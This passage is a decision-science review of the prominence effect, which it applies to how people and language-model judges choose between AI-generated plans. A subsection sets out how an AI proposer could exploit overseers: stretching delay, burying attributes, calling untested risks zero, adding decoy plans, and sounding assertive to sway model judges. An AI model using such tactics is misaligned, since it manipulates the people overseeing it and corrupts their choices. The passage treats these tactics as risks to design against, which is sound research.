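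However, the model explains why weights change from one choice to another, whereas the prominence effect is a difference between choice and matching. The model also doesn't identify the prominent attribute in the standard problems. Both engineers have positive scores for technical knowledge and human relations, so both dimensions are turned on twice and have equal weight. In the traffic-accident problem, neither programme has zero deaths or zero cost. If those are the only dimensions, none is turned on, and the formula divides zero by zero. Arad and Maltz deliberately left out other influences and don't offer the model as a complete account of attention.

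According to Arad and Maltz, Palmeira argues that a value of zero can make an attribute harder to compare because it removes a point of reference. His account implies that if a rival credit card charges a high interest rate, a card with a low rate could attract more students than one with no interest. Arad and Maltz's own model predicts that the card with no interest would do better.

### A rule for making the prediction

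These findings suggest that researchers can predict the prominent attribute before collecting any choices, either by asking a separate group which attribute matters more or by using a priority that the decision-makers have already stated. They can then expect that attribute to weigh more in choice than in matching, but should check for features of the task that could weaken or reverse the effect.

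| What to check | Prediction | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Which attribute people consider more important | It weighs more in choice than in matching | Good for ordinary problems with two numerical attributes, but a weak guide to the size of the effect |
| Which attribute people fill in when matching | It gains weight in matching, which can hide or reverse the effect | Good for bets; the medical and moral experiments agree but also confound numbers with importance |
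| Which attribute is hard to judge alone | It weighs more side by side than in separate evaluation | Good, but it doesn't explain the gap between choice and matching |
| Whether an option has exactly zero harm | Harm gains extra weight in choice | Limited, because it depends on wording and lacks a comparison with matching |

The table leaves out affect and defensibility because none of these experiments measured them separately and used them to predict the gap between choice and matching. Both fit some of the results after the fact. In Lemli and Landy's experiments, affect would favour the symptoms, but a wish to defend the choice could favour either attribute.

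The prediction is also most reliable when there are only two options. *Prominence versus dominance* (2013) reports seven experiments on how other options affect the weight people give an attribute. Adding options that were clearly better or worse than the main options could make people less likely to prefer the main option that was best on the more important attribute.

The rule gives a clear answer for the engineers because the instructions make technical knowledge more important, both attributes are scores, and either score can be the missing one. For the cancer programmes, importance probably adds weight to survival in choice, but filling in a survival rate adds weight to survival in matching. The rule doesn't determine which influence will be stronger, so it can't predict the direction of the gap.

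## Which answer should a decision-maker trust?

Correctly predicting which attribute will gain weight doesn't tell a decision-maker which answer to act on. Suppose a road-safety official fills in missing figures, and the answers imply that each life saved is worth $0.2 million. When choosing directly between programmes, the same official takes the safer one whenever each extra life saved costs less than $1 million. The official then receives three proposals.

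| Extra cost per extra life saved | If matching is right | If choice is right | If the official has no settled preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.15 million | Fund | Fund | Fund |
| $0.6 million | Reject | Fund | Open |
| $1.5 million | Reject | Reject | Reject |

The disagreement affects only proposals that cost between $0.2 million and $1 million per life. For those, the official has to decide whether choosing gives lives too much weight, matching gives them too little, or no definite value existed before someone asked.

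### The case against choice

The Swedish paper *The prominence effect in health-care priority setting* calls the effect a decision bias. It mainly argues that an official who refuses to trade safety against cost is trading some patients' health against that of others, because the health service's money could also buy health elsewhere. Suppose officials value an avoided death at 20 million kronor in matching but pay up to 100 million when they choose. Each death they avoid at 100 million uses money that could have avoided five deaths at the lower price. Officials who care most about lives therefore have a reason to distrust their own choices, provided that the cheaper opportunities exist and the money would go to them.

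The researchers expect politics to make the problem worse, because politicians have to justify their decisions to the public as well as to themselves. A principle such as never compromising on the quality of care is easy to defend, so reforms that save money may stall even when most people find them reasonable. This is a plausible extension of their experiment, but they didn't study the decisions of any health service.

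People's matching answers can also reflect a principle that their choices don't show. Most participants in the study by Erlandsson and colleagues valued male and female patients equally in matching but then chose to help the women. Breaking one tie this way does little harm, but a hospital that broke every tie this way would keep putting men last, and few people who had valued the patients equally would defend that policy. A hospital that trusted the matching answers would draw lots instead.

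### The case against matching

Matching answers can conflict with each other as well as with choices. In *forward and backward matching*, a person fills in one missing value and then, with that answer held fixed, fills in another. In the engineer problem, X scores 86 for technical knowledge and 76 for human relations, and Y scores 78 for technical knowledge. Suppose an employer fills in 90 for Y's human relations score. The researcher keeps that 90, removes X's technical score and asks the employer to fill it in. A consistent employer would write 86.

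*The effect of bi-criteria conflict on matching-elicited preferences* (Deparis et al., 2015) reports that the two directions give systematically different answers. If the employer wrote 84, for example, the forward answer would make a technical point worth 14/8, or 1.75, human relations points, and the backward answer would make it worth 14/6, or about 2.33. Scale compatibility would make the backward figure higher, because each attribute counts for more when the employer fills it in. At least one of the two answers must be wrong about the employer's exchange rate, whether or not we trust choice.

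Some matching answers also look too low to guide policy. The British participants in the pandemic experiment valued an extra life at about £60,000 on average, and a transport ministry that used this figure would reject most safety measures. If matching is the biased task, governments that base budgets on such answers spend too little on safety. Matching answers may contain less random error than choices, but that wouldn't remove any bias.

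People who see both of their answers might be able to say which one they regard as the mistake. In 1988, Tversky and colleagues tried this with 32 participants in a seminar, 21 of whom gave inconsistent answers in the direction the prominence effect predicts. When the researchers pointed out the inconsistency, all 21 moved their matching answer towards their choice.

Everyone treated the number as at least partly wrong, which seems to favour choice, but Tversky and colleagues thought the participants might merely have been compromising. People can adjust a number slightly, but they can only keep or reverse a choice. Suppose an employer chose X but wrote 75 for Y's missing technical score, which favours Y because Y's real score is 78. Raising the 75 to 77 brings it closer to agreeing with the choice, and raising it to 79 removes the contradiction. So someone who trusted both answers equally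 would probably still change the number. An interviewer who points out a contradiction also puts people under some pressure to remove it.

A fairer test would let people revise both answers by degrees. They could state how much better Y would have to be before they hired Y instead of X, and researchers could compare how far people moved that threshold with how far they moved the matching answer.

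### When there is no settled preference

*Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* defines preference more strictly. A person prefers one option to another only if they feel drawn to it, and the attraction lasts a reasonable time and survives irrelevant changes in how the options are presented. On this definition, an employer who picks X but gives a matching answer that favours Y has no preference between the two.

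People's answers change systematically with the task and not just at random, so the paper argues that it isn't enough to assume that the employer has a complete ranking and sometimes expresses it badly. Some psychologists keep the complete ranking by defining preference as whatever people choose. This works well enough for predicting choices but less well for giving advice. The paper gives the example of a recruiter who discovers that past hiring decisions were biased against a social group. A model that fitted those decisions perfectly would reproduce the bias, but the recruiter wants a procedure that would make different decisions.

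In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) take a similar view of public policy. They define values as standards that people use to judge outcomes and that they endorse after reflection. People construct these standards much as they construct concepts, and they can do it well or badly. People may act against a value, regret it, and still hold that value, so their behavior isn't always the best evidence of what they value.

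If people construct their preferences as they answer, a government can't find the value the public puts on a life just by running a better survey. It has to decide what information people should see and how long they should think, which gives the designers of the procedure some power over the result. They could limit that power by settling on the procedure before they know which proposals it will favour.

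### When refusing a trade-off is a commitment

All three positions assume that it is legitimate to trade one attribute against the other. Someone who always chooses the safer treatment could answer that lives are not for sale and that it is a mistake to ask for a price. In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) studied values that people refuse to trade, especially for money. They theorised that such values express absolute rules about actions, not judgments of consequences. On this theory, people who hold a protected value would think it about as wrong to destroy a small forest as a large one, and would feel bound not to destroy a forest themselves even if someone else will.

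Fiske and Tetlock (1997), in *Taboo Trade-offs*, note that people who have to put a price on their children, a friendship or their loyalty to their country find the question morally offensive. In later experiments by Tetlock and colleagues, summarised by Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues, proposals to trade a sacred value for money provoked moral outrage and attempts at moral cleansing. According to *What's bad is easy*, the taboo typically arises when people are asked to express a value in an unfamiliar unit such as dollars, as they are when they match lives against cost. Choosing between two treatments lets people act on the value without naming a price, although an observer can still work one out from their choice.

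A firm commitment should also hold when the question is reworded. Tanner and Medin (2004), in *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, found that framing did not affect people with strong protected values but clearly influenced people with few of them. This supports the view that some refusals to trade are stable commitments.

However, a strict protected value can't explain the usual prominence effect. Baron and Leshner describe such a value as an infinite exchange rate, which means no cost could make a safe treatment and a risky one equally good. But the Swedish participants whose choices the researchers analysed had each named a cost that did. Strict protected values fit better with the participants who gave unusable answers, many of whom the researchers suspected of protesting.

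Baron and Spranca's theory allows a subtler defence. If the rule concerns actions, a person could sincerely call two treatments equally attractive and still think it wrong to pick the one that kills 1% of patients. Choosing that treatment exposes patients to a risk, at least in the imagined case, while filling in a blank does not. The two responses would then answer different moral questions. This defence implies that the choice should hardly change if the risk fell to 0.01% or the safer treatment cost ten times as much. The Swedish experiment varied neither.

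Baron and Leshner tested how absolute such values are. In one experiment, 63 people said whether actions such as driving a fish species to extinction could be acceptable if the benefits were great enough. Some then tried to think of a benefit that would justify the action. Among those who did this for half the items, the share of protected values fell from 48% to 34% on those items and stayed almost the same on the others, at 46% and 47%.

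After brief reflection, people gave up some protected values but kept most of them. Those who searched for a justification started with 51 protected values on the items concerned. They gave up 17 and kept 34, including 16 for which they had just thought of a case that seemed to justify the action. In later experiments, people expressed fewer protected values when the harm was smaller or less likely, which suggests that they had a harm of a certain size in mind when they called a value absolute.

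People also tend to assume that their protected values won't conflict. In another experiment, participants imagined being president and having to cut one of two programmes. When both programmes served protected values, participants said in 23% of cases that such choices can always be avoided, compared with 12% when neither did. Yet in 66% of the conflicts between protected values, they didn't consider it immoral to cut either programme to save the other.

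Policy makers can't give everyone's protected values infinite weight. If a survey averages what people would pay to save a forest, one respondent with an infinite value makes the average infinite, and two respondents whose absolute values conflict make a decision impossible. But a decision-maker who still refuses a trade after considering what else the money could do has a reason to follow the direct choice. A refusal that disappears once they think of a single counterexample is a much weaker reason.

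### Asking in several ways

Decision analysts often avoid relying on a single question. In *Bi-Matching*, Delquié (1997) proposed asking people to adjust both attributes at once until two options are equally good, so that the answer isn't expressed in units of only one attribute. (Deparis and colleagues use "bi-matching" for forward and backward matching.) In four experiments with lotteries and riskless options, the trade-offs fell between those from matching on the more important attribute and those from matching on the less important one, but closer to the former. Response error appeared to be lower than in ordinary matching. People still gave the more important attribute more weight in choice than in bi-matching.

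Here is how an analyst might combine these methods for the employer. The answers are invented, but they follow the order that Delquié found.

| Task | Employer's answer | Human relations points per technical point |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in Y's human relations score | 90 | 14/8 = 1.75 |
| Fill in X's technical score, with Y at 78 and 90 | 84 | 14/6 = 2.33 |
| Adjust both of Y's scores until Y equals X | 81 and 87 | 11/5 = 2.2 |
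| Choose between X and various versions of Y, mixed in with other hiring decisions | X, until Y's human relations score reaches 98 | 22/8 = 2.75 |

The real Y trails X by 8 technical points and leads by 15 on human relations, so the two are equal if one technical point is worth 1.875 human-relations points. Only the employer's first answer gives a lower rate, which favours Y. Averaging the four rates would assume that they are equally reliable measurements of a fixed quantity, and that assumption is in doubt.

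Instead, the analyst explains what each rate would mean. At 1.75, the employer should accept a loss of 4 technical points for a gain of 7 human relations points. At 2.75, the same loss requires a gain of 11. The employer might realise that they had written 90 because it looked like a high score, and settle on a rate of 2.1. X's technical lead is then worth 16.8 human relations points, more than Y's lead of 15, so the employer hires X.

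The analyst should check the new rate on a pair of candidates that the employer hasn't seen. If one candidate leads by 10 technical points and the other by 20 human relations points, the rate of 2.1 narrowly favours the technical candidate. An employer who finds that unacceptable should reconsider the rate. If they accept it, their answers are at least consistent, though the order of the questions or the analyst's manner may have influenced those answers.

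If the employer can't settle on a rate, the analyst can keep the whole range from 1.75 to 2.75 and draw only the conclusions that hold throughout it. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* describes methods of this kind, in which one option is *necessarily preferred* to another if it ranks higher in every model that fits the person's statements.

| Candidate compared with X | Technical points behind | Human relations points ahead | Rate that makes them equal | Conclusion |
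|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 15 | 1.5 | X is better at every rate in the range |
| Y | 8 | 15 | 1.875 | Open |
| Q | 5 | 15 | 3 | Q is better at every rate in the range |

The employer can reject P and prefer Q to X without resolving the conflict between the methods. To decide between X and Y, they could arrange another interview, set a practical test, draw lots or wait. The paper mentions Danan and Ziegelmeyer's proposal to treat two options as incomparable when a person would pay a small amount to postpone the decision. But delay can be harmful. A government that postpones a road-safety programme is in effect choosing to accept the existing number of deaths.

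This method depends on the quality of the answers used to set the range. If matching is badly biased, keeping the rate of 1.75 in the range leaves the decision about Y open for no good reason. People who trust choice will therefore disagree with people who trust matching about the range too, but the analyst can show them which decisions depend on that disagreement.

Some methods add a *veto*, under which an option can't rank above another if it is much worse on any one attribute. The employer might decide that nobody who trails X by 20 or more technical points can rank above X, however good their human relations score. In health care, a veto could rule out treatments with a high risk of death while letting small risks be weighed against cost. A protected value could limit the decision this way without having infinite weight, which fits Baron and Leshner's finding that such values weaken when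 the harm is small.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

Several experiments bear on whether people can reduce the gap or the disagreements behind it, though most had another purpose.

| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| Point out the contradiction | All 21 inconsistent seminar participants moved their matching answer towards their choice |
| Ask for a trade-off first and include the person's own figure in the choice | The safer treatment still won 92% of the Swedish public's choices and 84% of the experts' |
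| Show how many patients a million dollars would treat | The tendency to move costly treatments up a priority list hardly changed |
| Adjust both attributes together | Response error fell, but choice still gave the more important attribute more weight |
| Think of benefits that would justify breaking a protected value | Protected values fell from 48% to 34% of answers |

Only the 1988 interviews told people that their choices conflicted with their own answers in the matching task. Their revisions reduced the inconsistency, but don't show which answer was better or whether people would avoid the same inconsistency in their next decision.

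The Swedish results show that asking for a trade-off first doesn't remove the effect. Asking first may still reduce the effect, but the study couldn't test this because every participant did the matching before the choice. Testing that would require a second group who chose between treatments at the same costs without matching them first.

Baron and Ubel's priority lists come closest to testing whether stating the exchange rate changes people's choices, since participants saw how many patients the money could treat. But the participants were revising a ranking, and the lists didn't state the cost of each unit of health. None of these experiments compared the choices of people who saw an explicit rate, such as 20 million kronor per avoided death, with the choices of people who didn't.

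Shubatt and Yang removed the usual reversal for bets by changing the unit of the valuations, but agreement between two answers doesn't prove that either is right.

The most common recommendation is to use structured decision aids that set out the advantages and disadvantages of each option and what else the money could buy. The Swedish researchers, citing earlier work by Slovic and others, give policy makers this advice in the hope that officials would then have to justify what they rejected as well as what they chose. The advice is sensible, but their experiment didn't include such an aid. A trial would have to measure both choice and matching, with and without the aid. If it showed only that officials chose the cheaper treatment more often, the aid might have made cost the more prominent attribute instead of helping them weigh it.

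## What would be overweighted in a choice between AI plans?

Suppose a company wants to build a chemical factory. Several AI systems each propose a plan, other AI systems criticise the plans, and a manager picks one. This is a simple case of what the researcher Eric Drexler calls an *open agency*. In his model, people state a goal, generative models produce many different plans, independent systems help compare and select them, and further systems carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with a schedule and a budget. He contrasts this with a single AI agent that forms its plans internally and acts on them. He thinks open agencies suit large tasks such as building a factory, deploying a communication system or developing a drug.

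If a person makes the final selection, they may have to choose between a safer plan and a faster one, and the prominence effect occurs in this kind of choice. They may already have done something close to matching, because Drexler suggests that a request for plans might include goals and budget constraints. For example, a manager might write in the request that a certain cut in accident risk is worth at most two months' delay. The prominence effect suggests that the same manager may later accept a longer delay for the same cut when choosing between plans.

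None of the experiments described so far used AI plans, and none of the studies below compares choice with matching for such plans. The predictions about plans are therefore inferences from decisions about engineers, road safety and medical treatment. The closest evidence about AI comes from studies that compare picking between the answers of language models (AI systems that generate text) with scoring them, and from studies of how people trade an AI system's accuracy against its ability to explain itself.

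### Picking an answer and scoring it

Developers often need to know which of two answers from a language model is better. They can show a judge (a person or another language model) both answers and ask for the better one, or ask the judge to score each answer on its own.

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both scores and pairwise comparisons of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small model. Scores ran from 1 to 7, and judges comparing two answers could call them equal.

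| Result of comparing the two methods | People, 500 pairs | GPT-3.5, about 42,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| A tie by one method only | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

The two methods disagreed in almost 60% of pairs, but mostly because one of them produced a tie. Different people did the scoring and the comparing, so some disagreement would have occurred even with the same method. When Bansal and colleagues checked one person's comparisons against the majority verdict of three others, counting half a point when only one side called a tie, they found 62.7% agreement. Counted the same way, the human scores and comparisons in the table agree 63.1% of the time. The table combines several people's judgments on each side, which should remove some noise, so the method may still have made a difference, but the 60% figure is a poor guide to how often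 it did.

Coarse scales add to the ties. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) found that scores on a five-point scale conflicted with direct comparisons in 23.3% of pairs when Meta's language model Llama-3.1-70B was the judge. Two answers with the same score counted as a conflict if one won the comparison. Conflicts fell to 14.9% when they used a finer scale and took a probability-weighted average of all the scores the model might have given. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the closeness of two answers affects both how inconsistent a model judge is and how often it disagrees with people. Part of the gap is probably noise in hard comparisons, as with the bets and phone plans that Shubatt and Yang studied.

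A model's picks can differ from its scores without being worse. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of answers, both by scoring each answer separately and by comparing the two directly. The separate scores tied in 59.8% of pairs, because GPT-5 used only about 20 values on a scale from 0 to 100, while the direct comparisons tied in 3.9%. Picking by score achieved 21% of the possible improvement over random picks, and picking by comparison achieved 61%. The pairs included 500 easy ones that inflated the results, but where the scores tied and a reference label favoured one answer, the comparisons still picked that answer 78.5% of the time.

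People can also agree with each other more when they compare items than when they score them one at a time. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), where experts judged aesthetic quality, each expert's ranking had a correlation of 0.78 to 0.92 with the group's consensus when they compared pairs, and 0.71 to 0.87 when they scored single items. The experts' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, so some of their disagreement in scoring may have come from using the scale differently and had little to do with the items.

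To predict choices between plans, we need to know which features gain weight in direct comparison, and Bansal and colleagues' examples conflict on this. They describe people who gave denser answers higher scores but preferred accurate ones in comparisons. In an example they discuss in detail, however, people preferred the denser answer in the comparison but marked it down for its density when scoring.

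The results for model judges are clearer. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) recorded which of two answers a model preferred, then rewrote the other answer to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering without changing its facts. Across four Llama and Qwen models, the rewriting reversed about 35% of preferences when the models compared the answers directly, but only 9% when they scored each answer separately.

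In another test, they told the judges to consider only whether an answer followed three formatting instructions. When an answer that broke one or two of them sounded assertive, direct comparisons became much less accurate, while separate scores remained about as accurate. Assertiveness gained weight in the comparison even though the judges had been told that a different attribute was primary, so we can't assume that model judges show the same prominence effect as people. One possible reason assertiveness gained weight is that direct comparisons rarely ended in a tie. When both answers followed every instruction, the judges called a tie in 2% to 7% of comparisons but gave equal scores in 85% to 93% of cases.

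These studies usually showed two answers to judges who picked but only one to judges who scored, so both the task and what the judge saw changed. Bansal and colleagues partly separated these changes by also collecting scores for answers shown side by side. These scores disagreed with the scores given to each answer separately in 58% of 500 pairs, about as often as the picks did. Seeing both answers may matter as much as having to pick one, although ties and noise probably also explain much of the disagreement. In the engineer problem, people see both candidates whether they choose or match, so a gap between picks and separate scores is not a prominence effect.

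Language models also choose between options with several attributes. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) presented each pair of options in both orders. Models never picked the same position twice in 1,260 comparisons where one option was better in every respect, but they did in 14% of trade-offs and 42% of pairs with equal value. If a model helps select plans, their order may therefore decide some close cases. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) examines whether models' stated and revealed preferences agree, with variations such as describing a treatment by the number of people who die instead of the number saved. The models still had to answer A or B, so these variations test the effect of wording, not the difference between choice and matching.

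### Trading accuracy for explanation

A plan or decision from an AI system may be accurate but hard to explain. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two citizens' juries in Britain that spent five days each on this trade-off in 2019. The 36 jurors heard expert witnesses and then voted on which of three AI systems an organisation should use in each of four situations.

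| Situation | Full explanation, less accurate than experts | Partial explanation, as accurate as experts | No explanation, more accurate than experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0% | 14% | 86% |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 3% | 6% | 92% |
| Recruitment | 19% | 56% | 25% |
| Criminal justice | 42% | 36% | 22% |

The same jurors favoured accuracy in health care and gave explanation at least equal weight elsewhere. For a stroke, they argued that an explanation is of little use if the diagnosis is wrong. In the other two situations, an explanation could help people improve their prospects or expose bias in the system. Only 28% called explanation at least fairly important for a stroke, compared with 72% for criminal justice. An organisation therefore can't assume that the same attribute is primary for all its AI systems. But the votes don't show a prominence effect, because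 nobody stated what level of accuracy would have made two systems equally good.

Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) found in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* that importance ratings can mislead when people rate an attribute by itself. People rated explainability as more important when the stakes were high. But when 112 people, and later another 1,344, set a slider between a fully accurate system with no explanation and a fully explainable one with no accuracy, they favoured accuracy, and more strongly at high stakes. Higher stakes apparently made both attributes matter more, with a larger increase for accuracy. Researchers who want to predict a choice should therefore ask people to compare the two attributes instead of rating one alone. The slider task was neither choice nor matching, because people picked a point on a scale instead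 of choosing between two systems or saying what would make them equal.

Other researchers use *choice-based conjoint* surveys, in which people repeatedly choose between options with varying features, to estimate how much each feature influences the choices. In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, 596 respondents in Singapore considered AI systems that advise doctors. Responsibility for the decision accounted for 31.5% of the total importance and explainability for 27.7%. Respondents preferred doctors to remain responsible, which suggests that human approval would also influence a choice between AI plans.

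*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* contrasts the juries with a conjoint survey in dermatology, where explainability had 26.6% of the importance and diagnostic accuracy 20.6%. The importance of a feature in such a survey depends on how much the feature varies, which could explain the apparent reversal more simply than the difference in how people were asked. If every system on offer were between 90% and 92% accurate, accuracy could hardly influence the choices, however much people cared about it. The patients in the survey and the jurors in Britain may also have wanted different things.

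Two earlier studies each used one half of the missing comparison between matching and choice. *HIVE* (2021), which evaluates visual explanations of AI decisions, asked a matching question: how accurate would a model without explanations have to be for participants to use it over one with explanations? *Interpretable Companions for Black-Box Models* (2020) showed people the accuracy of a simple rule and an unexplained model and let them choose. About 80% accepted the rule when it lost up to 4% of the other model's accuracy, and at least 30% still preferred it at a loss of 25%. Researchers could put both questions to similar groups, using the same figures, to test whether accuracy or explanation counts for more in choice than in matching.

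### Which features of a plan would gain weight?

The table uses the earlier rule to predict which attribute will gain weight in a choice, on the assumption that most people in a separate group say safety matters most for the task.

| Feature of the plan | Weight in choice compared with matching | How firm the prediction is |
|---|---|---|
| Stated accident risk | Higher | Fairly firm, because it resembles the road-safety and treatment problems |
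| Zero risk against a small risk | Higher still | Weak, because the appeal of zero depends on wording |
| Reversibility | Probably higher | Weak, because its verbal form could produce the same result |
| Human sign-off | Probably higher | Weak, because the evidence comes from choices alone |
| Cost | Lower | Fairly firm when the other attribute is safety |
| Delay | Lower | Moderate, because most of the experiments on safety used money |
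| Monitoring load | Probably lower | Weak, because monitoring can also count as safety |
| Diffuse or hard-to-state harm | Unclear | No firm basis for a prediction |

Reversibility is harder to test when it is described as a yes-or-no attribute. Suppose one plan can be undone and the other cannot, but the second is three months faster. As in the beach clean-up problem, a matching question can leave out only the number, so scale compatibility could make reversibility seem to gain weight in choice even if nobody thought it the more important attribute. Researchers could avoid this by giving the number of days needed to undo each plan, so that a matching question could leave out either number.

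Human sign-off has a similar problem, since a plan either requires a person's approval or doesn't. It may also be easy to defend, because an overseer can say that a responsible person checked every step. But a plan can require approval from someone who has no time to examine it, and such a signature may not make the plan any less risky.

If an overseer sees the hours that staff spend on monitoring as a burden, safety should outweigh those hours more heavily in a direct choice. But more monitoring could also make a plan look safer. To test the prediction, researchers would have to state each plan's accident risk with the monitoring already included, so that the hours count only as a burden.

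A plan might do diffuse harm, such as slowly making a hospital dependent on one supplier or weakening public trust. If the description leaves the harm out, the harm can't influence either choice or matching. If the harm is described in words beside a precise accident risk, a choice based on the harm may be hard to defend, so the harm could lose weight. In matching, people would have to fill in some other attribute, such as cost, which would also reduce the harm's weight. Nobody has measured which reduction is larger. In either task, the harm may get too little weight simply because nobody can say how large it is.

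### An example with invented numbers

Suppose two plans for the chemical factory reach the manager, who has to choose between them. Safety is the primary attribute.

| Plan | Risk of a serious accident | Time to complete |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | 9 months |
| B | 1% | 3 months |

Before seeing the complete plans, the manager filled in how long A could take and still be as good as B. The manager answered five months, accepting a plan that takes two months longer than B if its risk is half a percentage point lower. A actually takes nine months, so by this answer the manager should take B. The same exchange rate favours B whichever figure the manager has to fill in.

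| Missing figure | Real value | Answer that fits the manager's exchange rate |
|---|---|---|
| Time for A | 9 months | 5 months |
| Time for B | 3 months | 7 months |
| Risk of B | 1% | 2% |
| Risk of A | 0.5% | None, because even zero risk would not make up for the delay |

The manager may still choose A. A is better by half a percentage point and B by six months, so the manager will choose A if they accept more than six months' delay for that half point. Six months is three times the delay in the matching answer, so whether a reversal occurs depends on how much more weight safety gets in choice. The next table applies the changes in weight from two of the 1988 problems.

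| Weight of safety in choice, relative to matching | Delay accepted for half a point | Plan chosen |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 2 months | B |
| 1.2 times as high, as for technical knowledge in the engineer problem | 2.4 months | B |
| 3 times as high | 6 months | Either |
| 5.3 times as high, as for lives in the traffic-accident problem | About 10.6 months | A |

Accident risk is more like the traffic-accident problem than like a technical score, so a reversal is plausible. But 5.3 was an unusually large change, and no one has estimated the corresponding figure for AI plans. If A took 15 months, the manager would still choose B even with a change that large.

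Choosing A is not necessarily a mistake, because the matching answer could be the one that is wrong. The manager might be willing to accept eight months' delay for the lower risk, in which case they should have written 11 months for A. If they started from B's three months and adjusted only halfway, they would have written seven, which favours B even though A is the better plan by their own standard. The manager may also have thought more carefully about the victims of an accident when the decision was real.

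The better plan also depends on how much harm the delay does. Suppose the plans are for developing a drug that would save 100 lives in every month that it is available. A's extra six months would lead to 600 deaths that the drug could have prevented. B's extra half a percentage point of risk would lead to as many deaths on average only if an accident killed 120,000 people. For any smaller accident, B would save more lives, and it would be misleading to call A the safe plan. A description that lists accident risk under "safety" and the months under "schedule" hides the deaths caused by delay, whether the overseer chooses or matches.

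The prediction changes with the overseer's role. Suppose another manager must choose between the same two plans to end a power shortage, and has been told that speed matters most. They still fear an accident because the site is close to a city, and in the matching task they answer that the half point is worth seven months' delay. A takes six months longer than B, so by this answer A is the better plan.

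Speed is now the primary attribute and should gain weight in choice. If its relative weight rises by a factor of just 1.2, the half point becomes worth about 5.8 months of delay instead of seven, and the manager picks B. The prominence effect would then lead to the riskier plan. However, assigning people a role may not change which attribute they consider primary. In the British pandemic experiment, the treasury role shifted people's choices, but the health role had no clear effect.

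### Could a proposer exploit the effect?

A system that proposes plans could gain from the effect without stating anything false. In the factory example, the manager's matching answer shows that they would accept a two-month delay to reduce the risk by half a point. If choice multiplies the weight of safety by 5.3, the system could win with a plan that is half a point safer but takes up to 10 months longer than its rival. It could use the extra eight months for things the manager never asked for, or plan inefficiently. But people may stop deciding by the primary attribute when the other plan is overwhelmingly better on the secondary one, so a plan that reduced the risk from 0.5% to 0.49% and took five years longer would probably lose.

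A proposer could also influence the choice through the way it lists the attributes. It could put accident risk at the top and leave delay to a footnote, or divide safety into several lines that all favour its own plan. It could describe a risk as zero because no test had found a hazard. If it may submit several plans, it could add one that is slightly worse than its favourite in every respect. In Simonson's experiments, adding such an option made the favoured one easier to justify. None of these tactics is certain to work on a choice between AI plans, and *Prominence versus dominance* found that extra options can backfire.

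The best evidence that a proposer could exploit direct comparison comes from a test of writing style. Tripathi and colleagues took the three lowest-ranked models on a set of conversations and rewrote their answers to sound more assertive. The models rose sharply in a ranking based on direct comparisons and much less in one based on separate scores, although the content of their answers had not improved. The judges were language models, so the result applies more directly to the AI critics in an open agency than to the person who makes the final choice.

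Training could have a similar effect without anyone designing a tactic. Bansal and colleagues trained one selection model on GPT-3.5's comparisons and another on its scores, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. They then measured how often the picked answers beat a reference model's, according to human judges.

| Selection model trained on | Gain when people compared answers | Gain when people scored answers |
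|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 11.2 percentage points | About 4 percentage points |
| Scores | 5.3 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

The model trained on comparisons looked much better only when people judged it by comparison. If developers trained a proposer on the plans that overseers pick, it might likewise learn to produce plans that win direct choices, including by sacrificing the secondary attribute. This is only an analogy, because the experiment used short answers to everyday instructions.

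Drexler's separation of roles offers some protection, because the system that proposes a plan need not be the one that describes it to the overseer. The organisation could decide on the attributes, their units and their order before seeing any plans, and have independent critics fill in the figures. It could show model judges each pair of plans in both orders. It could record the overseer's matching answers beforehand and flag any choice that contradicts them. These measures would make exploitation harder to hide, but the Swedish treatment study suggests that asking for a trade-off first would not remove the prominence effect.

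Drexler's suggestion that poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection could make the problem worse. It is a sensible precaution against hidden flaws, but it also favours plans whose advantages are easy to state. A critic could reduce the problem by asking for a better explanation before the overseer rejects the plan.

### An experiment that would test the predictions

Researchers could give four groups the same pairs of plans. In each group, half would read that safety matters most for the task, and half would read that speed does.

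| Group | What people see | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | Both plans | Pick one |
| Matching | Both plans, with one figure missing | Fill in the figure that makes them equal |
| Joint rating | Both plans | Score each plan |
| Separate rating | One plan | Score it |

The missing figure should be the risk for some people and the time for others, because the attribute people fill in gets extra weight. The risks also have to be high enough for every blank to have a possible answer. With risks of 2% and 2.5% instead of 0.5% and 1%, the manager in the factory example could fill in 1% for the risk of A. Separate groups should say in advance which attribute matters more in each role and which plan they would rather defend to a critic, which would help to distinguish importance from justifiability.

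Comparing joint with separate ratings would show the effect of seeing both plans, and comparing joint ratings with choices would show the effect of having to pick one. Studies of language models' answers have mostly not separated these effects. Another group could fill in the missing figure after being told that the plans are real and that someone will carry out the better one, since people may take filling in a hypothetical figure less seriously than making a decision.

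To separate a change of weight from random error, the researchers should vary how long A takes, for example from 4 to 15 months, and compare the length at which half of the choosers pick A with the median matching answer. If safety gets more weight in choice, people should accept a longer delay when they choose than when they match.

The experiment wouldn't need to be very large to find a strong effect. If 55% of choosers and 35% of matching answers favoured A, about 95 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference in one role. Detecting a smaller gap, or a difference between the two roles, would take many more people. *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 3,000 American respondents, who chose repeatedly between medical AI systems that differed in performance, governance and supervision by clinicians, so a study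 on that scale is feasible.

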